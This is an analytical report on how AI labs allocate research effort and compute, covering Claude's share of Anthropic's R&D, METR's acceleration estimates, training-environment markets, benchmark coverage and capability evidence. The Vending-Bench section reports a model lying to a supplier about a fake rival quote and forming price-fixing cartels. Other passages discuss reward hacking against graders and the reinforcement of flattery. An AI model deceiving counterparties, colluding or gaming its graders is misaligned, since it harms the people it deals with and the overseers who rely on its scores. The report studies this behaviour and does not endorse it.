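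The multiple had been eight in the second quarter, and Anthropic acknowledged that even this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter probably reflects how freely agents write code more than how much useful work got done. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was somewhat too high as well.

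Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development, up from almost nothing in February. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Claude did large parts of the work under close direction in about 90 percent of cases, and did none of it entirely alone.

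To produce the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 types at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had automated it. A systematic error in Claude's judgement could affect both stages. A constant error would distort the measured level of automation more than its growth, but newer versions of Claude may judge differently.

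The share looks smaller when measured in computing power. In one week of July, AI-driven work took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Claude may mostly lead tasks that need less computing power, though some of the gap could reflect growth between July and August.

The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed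 the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR's central estimate can be used to roughly calculate the value of an AI company's use of its own models. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in pace, the pace without it would be 1.2 times the old one instead of twice, so AI makes research about 1.67 times as productive. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. If research took half the bill, matching that productivity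 without AI would have required about $3 billion of extra computing, about 18 percent of the company's sales in the same period.

That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It applies an estimate from the autumn to spending from the first half of the year, when AI helped less, and it leaves out savings on staff. Research also tends to have diminishing returns, so buying the same progress with more chips might cost much more.

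Outside customers therefore probably still provide the larger reward for agentic skill, but the developer may well be one of its own biggest customers. SnipVote's *Anthropic's internal AI use, at retail prices, now exceeds its employee pay* (2026) contains two machine-written summaries of a *Business Insider* story that reported this finding. The summaries give different dates, and retail prices overstate what the use costs Anthropic. Even so, paying thousands of people would cost far more than the $2.2 million a year that an average large customer spends.

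AI companies' own use of their models also rewards particular skills. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The researchers, who study their own employer, conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do. This is an example of Branwen's argument from delay, and Anthropic can act on it by training its next model to need less checking.

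Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, the model must speed up a small training program while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to work on is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the human's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test favours the model, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. But it shows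 what the company itself needs from its models. Once agents can run experiments, the valuable skill is deciding which experiments are worth the computing power. That requires the long-range planning in strategic capability, and much less of the other part, anticipating how people will respond.

There is little sign of similar internal demand for interpersonal skill. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's sales staff closed more deals as they adopted AI tools, but the tools might only have prepared the paperwork. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, as a "gift economy". The employee said that Claude does the same favours faster, but that each one is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

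Other developers have similar aims. OpenAI's staff already use Codex far more heavily than its customers do, and in October 2025 Altman set a goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

Mowshowitz, a writer who read Anthropic's share filing closely, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, Anthropic's own demand for AI is part of its strategy, and its engineers use Claude heavily for more than convenience.

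But a company selling shares has a financial reason to describe its future this way, even if its warnings are sincere. A product that speeds up its own improvement sounds more valuable than one that programmers pay for until a rival offers a lower price. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, while also urging an industry-wide pause.

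Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is more reliable on release dates and sales than on why the company chose coding three years earlier. Investors can sue over false statements of fact, which is a good reason to trust the dates and sales figures. The cover carries the standard notice that regulators have not judged the filing's accuracy, and they could not easily test the company's reasons for choosing coding.

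Anthropic's incentives don't always favour exaggeration, since a company might want to report a large speedup to investors but a small one to people worried about safety. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

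Statements a company made before it succeeded are more useful, since it can't have invented them to explain its success. In April 2023, when Anthropic had hardly any revenue, TechCrunch described a pitch to investors in which the company predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. The company expected that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pitch was written to raise money, but it shows Anthropic was aiming to automate work almost two years before it released Claude Code.

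Anthropic's founders will also be able to act on such beliefs when customers disagree. After the share sale, a company they own will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust will choose most of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. If its leaders think AI research agents matter more than anything else they could build, they can keep funding them through weak sales, which an ordinary company's shareholders might not allow.

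## Where research money and effort go

AI companies' spending shows their priorities better than their explanations do, though they publish few details about it. 岳 reports that Menlo Ventures estimates the cost of developing AI models at $102.5 billion a year. Businesses spend $176.8 billion a year on using AI, so the firm calculates that each dollar of development brings in $1.70 of revenue. This ratio doesn't measure profit, because developers also pay for the computing power that serves customers, and some of the revenue goes to companies that build applications without training models. The calculation also leaves out consumers, who provide half of OpenAI's revenue.

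The estimate for development seems about right. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing power in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If each company devoted a little over half of its computing spending to research, the two would together spend nearly $50 billion a year on it. Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers could easily account for the rest.

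### How labs divide their computing power

AI companies use computing power to develop models and to run them for customers. The table combines estimates by Epoch AI with figures from Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* and press reports on Anthropic's share filing. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development | Serving customers |
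|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third |
| MiniMax | Before share sale | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Z.ai | Before share sale | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion |

These sources are not fully independent. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 come from a single report in *The Information*, which quoted the company's projections, and Voronoi gives the same numbers. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion by subtracting the reported 40 percent gross margin from $4.5 billion of revenue and assuming the rest was all spent on computing power.

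Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect developers to spend similar amounts on training models and on running them. A developer can often reach the same quality by training a model for longer or by using more computing power for each answer. Suppose that doubling the training budget halves the cost of every answer without lowering its quality. A company that spends $2 billion on training and $8 billion on serving customers could then spend $4 billion on each and save $2 billion, which is the most it could save by shifting spending to training.

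If this is roughly right, training budgets should grow with usage. Agents process far more text than people do when they chat, so the same saving per token is worth more for agents' work. This market-size effect favours agentic skills even if chatbot users value each answer more highly.

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. These percentages are rough because they depend on assumptions about chip rental prices and how efficiently each company used its chips. Still, the companies seem to choose their research direction mostly through experiments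 that outsiders never see.

MiniMax offers a rare chance to compare research spending with revenue for one product. Its video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40 percent of the estimated cost of the company's final training runs in 2025, and Hailuo products earned 32.7 percent of its revenue. The similar shares aren't evidence that research follows sales, because the cost estimate for Hailuo 02 ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and Denain and Wu partly justified their central figure of $18 million by the revenue. MiniMax also runs Talkie, a companion app, on its general text models, so the cost of making Talkie a good companion doesn't appear separately.

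Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how labs allocate computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing, according to EconoTimes. A similar figure for coding or conversation would be harder to define because one experiment can improve both.

### The market for training tasks

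Purchases of training environments reveal more about the direction of a lab's research, because the lab has to decide what kind of work each environment should teach. Around the beginning of 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that sell to them.

Specialised start-ups sell environments to AI labs, as do older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which can quickly recruit large numbers of experts. Labs also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. Software companies probably help with environments based on their own products. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe on shopping.

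| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Typical contract | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

The high price of exclusive use may reflect how much labs want skills that their rivals lack. It could also compensate the seller for losing sales to three or four other labs.

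Total spending on reinforcement learning (RL) environments is uncertain. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, calls Anthropic the largest single buyer of coding and computer-use environments but puts its spending at tens of millions of dollars a year. The analysis forecast that labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still put Anthropic's below $500 million. The larger figure may cover more kinds of work, and Anthropic may not spend the amount it discussed.

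Sellers' revenue doesn't show how much money goes to reinforcement learning environments. Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* estimates that Mercor was bringing in $1.0 billion a year by February 2026, against $60 million for Fleet, which specialises more in environments. Surge earned over a billion dollars in a year from labs such as OpenAI and Google, according to *The Future of Reinforcement Learning Environments in AI Development*, an anonymous summary. But Surge and Mercor also sell other kinds of data, and Mercor earns recruiting fees.

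Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task. At that rate, a million tasks priced at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion to buy and another $2.4 billion to use. The purchase price is only about a tenth of Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter. A lab might prefer expensive tasks because a cheap, badly designed one wastes more in computing power than it saves in price.

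Labs started with mathematics and coding. Interest in mathematics may since have declined because the tasks, though cheap to write, don't improve other skills as much. Coding remains a large part of the market, and its training environments have become more like a programmer's real work, with project-management tools as well as code. Orders for office tasks, such as filing expenses, making spreadsheets and updating customer records, were growing significantly. One founder said that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

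That quotation gives equal credit to demand and checkability. Ease of grading alone can't explain the change in orders, though, because orders for coding held up better than orders for mathematics, which is at least as easy to grade. Office work needs replicas that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and labs paid for them anyway. They seem willing to pay to make valuable work easier to grade, at least when the result is a file or a database record that a program can inspect.

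Professional work has attracted similar spending. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had recruited more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help train its AI to build financial models. Mercor supplies training environments for healthcare and law as well as coding, though some of the healthcare environments may again be for paperwork.

### Paying for better conversation

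Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned growing interest in training models over several exchanges with a user. It was one of a few smaller trends alongside coding and office work, and Barber and Denain mention no orders for teaching, care or companionship. The training could include conversations about a cancelled flight, so not all of it would improve interpersonal skill.

Grading conversations by hand would cost less than one might expect. Suppose a lab writes 10,000 counselling scenarios and has a model attempt each one 64 times. If counsellors earn $60 an hour and spend five minutes grading each attempt, grading costs $3.2 million, or $320 per scenario. That per-scenario cost is within the usual price range for a single task, and a fraction of what a lab spends on computing power to train on it.

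Time and reliability are bigger obstacles. The grading would take about 53,000 hours, so 1,000 counsellors would each need more than a week, and training would have to wait for their scores. They might also disagree, and they couldn't tell from five minutes with a transcript whether a client felt better a month later. A lab can replace them with a model that imitates their ratings, but the model in training may learn to get high ratings from it without helping the client. This is called reward hacking, and the interviewees considered it one of their main problems even in software, where graders can run the program.

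Some labs have paid for expert help with conversation. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Some criteria assess communication, such as whether a reply asks for missing information or suits the person's level of knowledge. Programmers' existing tests can often grade code, but the doctors had to write new criteria for every conversation. A model could then apply those criteria automatically.

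Google worked with education specialists to train LearnLM, a family of models for teaching, and later built it into Gemini. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to users in distress. The Raine family had sued the company two months earlier, so OpenAI may have been motivated more by fear of further harm and lawsuits than by sales. Neither project has a published budget that can be compared with spending on coding.

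Counting environments also understates the effort that goes into conversation. Before labs bought environments, they paid people to compare replies and used the ratings to train chatbots to be helpful and polite. Barber and Denain note that people in the industry usually treat this work as a separate category. It made up much of the older data companies' business, and labs can now collect ratings from their own users for free. A lab could therefore spend little on interpersonal environments while still training heavily on people's reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

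### Benchmarks compared with jobs

Benchmarks are easier to study than private purchases because most are public. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They sampled the larger benchmarks, which left 10,288 tasks, and had a language model match each task to the jobs and work activities it involved. People also checked 90 of the tasks, and their agreement with the model was about 90 percent.

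For each activity, the team multiplied the number of workers in every occupation by O*NET's rating of the activity's importance to that job. This gives a rough measure of how much the economy depends on the activity, though it doesn't count the hours people spend on it. A second calculation also included wages.

Benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. Wang and colleagues estimate that this group makes up 7.6 percent of American employment. Other counts are nearer 4 percent, and the difference may come from the team's adjustment for how much of each job is digital. By either measure, programming gets far more attention than its share of jobs would suggest. Other fields that also rely heavily on computers get very little.

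| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Management and law are underrepresented in benchmarks even though they pay well, so high wages alone don't attract benchmark designers. Low-paid personal care is also underrepresented. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers favour work that is easy to describe and check. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they inferred it from the gaps in coverage and didn't measure how hard each field's work is to grade. Many benchmarks also come from universities, which don't sell the resulting skills and have their own reasons to choose a cheap, clear test.

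The imbalance is similar for activities. Two of the 41 activities, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks but account for only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment on the team's measure. The benchmarks barely cover the category of interacting with others, which matters in most jobs, and Wang and colleagues classify only two of the 43 benchmarks as social. In the larger of the two, Sotopia, AI systems act out encounters such as bargaining with a stranger, so even this small share includes skills useful for strategy.

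Part of the gap comes from how the team chose benchmarks. They included only tests that have a system act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or desktop, and that contain at least some tasks resembling real work. This excludes tests like HealthBench, which grade a reply in a conversation. The collection also lacks τ²-Bench, which uses simulated customers. The study gives good evidence that agent researchers neglect interpersonal work, but weaker evidence about AI research as a whole.

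The number of tasks is also a poor measure of effort. Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, contain 49,104 of the original tasks, or 68 percent. GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals, contains only 220, yet it covers at least as many fields of work as any other benchmark, and more activities. If each of those 220 tasks took an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, writing them would cost $220,000. A program can generate thousands of similar online shopping tasks for almost nothing. Sampling reduced the weight of the largest benchmarks, but each sampled task still counts the same, regardless of how much it cost to create.

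Newer benchmarks go beyond programming but still cover only parts of each job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests models on business cases. Its tasks cover two of the ten work activities relevant to economists and two of the twelve relevant to advertising sales representatives. A sales representative's written analysis is much easier to turn into a test than the meeting where the client decides whether to buy.

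People who use agents direct them to a wider range of work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined agent skills (written instructions for doing a particular task) that people had published on GitHub. It matched them to 748 occupations and found that they covered nearly the full range, although most contributors were technically sophisticated early adopters. Writing instructions takes much less work than building an environment, so people can try agents on jobs that nobody has made a grader for. The skills don't show whether an agent did the job well.

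The private environments used to train models may differ from public benchmarks. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Labs can also use the same tasks for training and benchmarking. When a lab trains on tasks that resemble a public test, the test is no longer an independent measure of what the training achieved. Researchers who then treat benchmarks as evidence of effort and benchmark scores as evidence of progress may be counting the same information twice.

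Job advertisements could provide a separate record of where effort goes. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings by Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher could count how many teachers, therapists and software engineers the companies seek, though contractors who write training tasks often work for other firms and so wouldn't appear in the count.

### What investors fund

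Venture capitalists invest in what they expect customers to buy in a few years. Palazzolo reported in *Everyone Wants To Be a Reinforcement Learning Startup* that investors were hearing pitches from dozens of reinforcement-learning start-ups a week. The number of pitches indicates how many founders wanted funding, but not how much they raised.

Large investments in late 2025 favoured coding in dollar terms. The coding company Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November at a valuation of $29.3 billion. The customer service company Sierra raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $10 billion. Hippocratic AI, whose agents talk to patients by phone, raised $126 million in November at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

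Relative to sales, however, investors valued Sierra more highly than Cursor. Sierra's valuation was about 100 times the $100 million in annual revenue it announced that November, while Cursor's was about 29 times its $1 billion in annual revenue. This suggests that investors didn't take low current revenue as a sign of low future demand. It doesn't prove that they saw more potential in service than in coding, because small companies often get higher multiples for their ability to grow faster.

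These investments affect the underlying models only indirectly. An application start-up may spend its money on salespeople, connections to customers' databases and access to models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The labs receive some of that money as revenue, but the start-up's investors don't decide what the labs train. Venture investors can also overlook what workers want, as the comparison of start-ups with workers' wishes suggested.

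### Patents, papers and public money

Governments once had much more influence over the direction of AI. In *The direction of technical change in AI*, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021) studied 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. They measured each patent's influence on all later inventions by tracing chains of citations, rather than counting only direct ones. An early patent on recognising handwriting could be very influential if it led to a long series of others, even if few cited it directly.

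Federal agencies and state departments held 929 of the patents, and another 3,597 acknowledged government funding. Together these made up about 4 percent of the total, but they had a large effect on later inventions. Patents that government bodies filed themselves had the strongest effect. Government influence was greatest in the early years and weakened as private incentives took over.

The Navy, Army and Air Force held 585 of the 929 patents, while the Department of Health and Human Services held 29. The armed forces were also potential users of what they paid for, so these patents partly reflected demand from a large public buyer. Most AI patents in the study concerned tasks such as recognising images and speech, controlling the position of vehicles and processing data.

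Governments may have chosen fields that were about to grow. To address this, Iori and colleagues compared similar patents with and without government support and used another statistical method designed to separate cause from selection. Their main results held. But the data end in 2019, before companies sold chatbots to the public, and labs now keep many of their most valuable methods secret.

Since then, research on the most capable models has moved even further into companies. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Universities still led by another measure, as the largest source of the most highly cited papers.

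Research papers also cost much less to produce than large training runs. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research across most of science, has a budget of about $9 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The five leading developers probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, but universities own little of the rest.

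Public money could still achieve a lot if spent on writing and grading tasks. At $2,000 each, 10,000 practice lessons with teacher-designed graders would cost $20 million. A public agency could give them to every developer, which would make better tutors cheaper to train without the agency having to train a model itself. Labs would still have to decide whether better tutoring was worth the computing power.

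## Which capabilities came first, and whether demand or ease explains it

In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index well enough to satisfy a client. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 percent. AI's interpersonal skills have improved too, but researchers have mostly measured them in short written exchanges, and some of the most striking results date from before AI companies sold coding agents. Agentic work attracted heavy spending and was also easy to grade, so separating the effects of the two requires examining skills that had only one of these advantages.

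### Agentic work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent therefore means an increase from about six acceptable projects to about a hundred.

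One model accounted for about half of that gain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 17.9 percent for the previous version and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index leaves out jobs that require working in a team or talking with the client, such as tutoring, so it doesn't measure whether agents improved at those. None of the fourteen tests in Anthropic's table measures teaching, care or conversation.

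FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's change to their software, a stricter standard than passing tests. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for the first version and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. On version 2.0, released in October 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4 percent.

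METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on each task and then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

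A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

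The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more when it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

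The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Agents do much worse inside the companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They passed 79 percent of training-run checks but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data with extrapolations from METR's tests. At an 80 percent success rate, its adjusted horizon for OpenAI's real work was about 16 minutes,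 1/33 of the extrapolated horizon.

These figures are compatible if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. If we take three hours as typical of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the formula gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tests. Some of the gap may come from projects that require knowledge an outsider lacks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. AI agents have improved very fast, but the tests that are easiest to grade overstate how much of an employee's work these agents can do.

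### Businesses and games

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep to a plan while other parties act against it. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with late deliveries, refund demands and dishonest suppliers. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) says in the talk *Vending-Bench* that a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks shown.

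Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, roughly an eighth of that. Its successors don't seem to have improved steadily. According to Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 underperformed, although Anthropic sold it as its model for the most ambitious coding and professional work. If that summary is right, better coding ability did not automatically make the model better at managing a business.

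Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that did anticipate how others would respond. Fable 5 told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper quote from a rival, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A score based only on money doesn't penalise such behaviour, so a higher score can come from better planning or from breaking more rules.

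Specialised systems were already playing some strategic games at a high level years earlier. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of *Diplomacy*, in which seven players negotiate privately and then move simultaneously. It finished in the top 10 percent of people who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system trained for *Diplomacy*. Its success is good evidence that AI can learn strategy when the rules are fixed and each game has a result, but much weaker evidence that AI can run a hospital.

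### Service, support and teaching

AI has improved at simulated customer service about as fast as at office work. When researchers at the company Sierra introduced τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the cases. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 98 percent of the telecom cases and 89 percent of the retail cases in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. These tests mainly reward resolving the case, so a brusque agent can score as well as a kind one.

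Call centres give some evidence on AI's kindness. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers who were given replies suggested by an early language model. Workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, with larger gains for beginners. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. Workers still sent the replies themselves, so the study measured how AI assists people who have their own social skills.

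In many studies of emotional support, judges rate single replies. Ayers and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from the discussion site Reddit. Health professionals, who didn't know which answers were which, rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5 percent of the doctors'. The doctors were unpaid volunteers and wrote about a quarter as much, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

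A few trials measure whether chatbot users get better. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. The trial doesn't show whether Therabot was as good as a therapist, because the waiting group received no treatment.

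The results of tutoring trials depend heavily on how the tutor works. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils AI help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in the exam, taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but did not raise exam marks.

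A developer that graded its tutor on pupils' practice answers would have given the ordinary chatbot a good grade. Grading it accurately required testing the pupils again without the chatbot.

Persuasion is easier to grade, because researchers can ask people their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 models in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Training models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive. For negotiation, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 bargaining sessions between AI agents, using instructions that contestants wrote. Warm agents tended to get better results overall, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

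AI's interpersonal capabilities are therefore uneven. It has made clear progress in conversations that end in a corrected account or a changed opinion, but there is less evidence of progress in teaching pupils lessons they still understand a year later.

### Why grading matters

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2001 essay, *Verification, The Key to AI*, that an AI system can maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the idea its current form, which he named the verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good answer is and can check many answers quickly and with little error. He added that scores should rank answers by quality as well as show which are right.

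Some simple mathematics shows why error matters. Suppose one way of answering succeeds with probability a and another with probability b, and the grader gives the wrong verdict with probability p. The grader will then pass the first with probability p + a(1 − 2p) and the second with probability p + b(1 − 2p). The measured difference is

(a − b)(1 − 2p)

If a grader errs 30 percent of the time, the developer sees only 40 percent of the difference that a perfect grader would show, and needs about six times as many attempts to detect it equally reliably. The number of attempts required grows with 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the grader's error rate.

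Grading six times as many attempts by hand would raise the cost of the hypothetical counselling project from $3.2 million to about $20 million, which is expensive but still small compared with Anthropic's computing bill. Bias is a worse problem, because if counsellors consistently prefer flattering replies, more grading teaches the model to flatter more reliably. Checkability therefore depends less on the price of a grade than on whether the grade measures what the customer needs.

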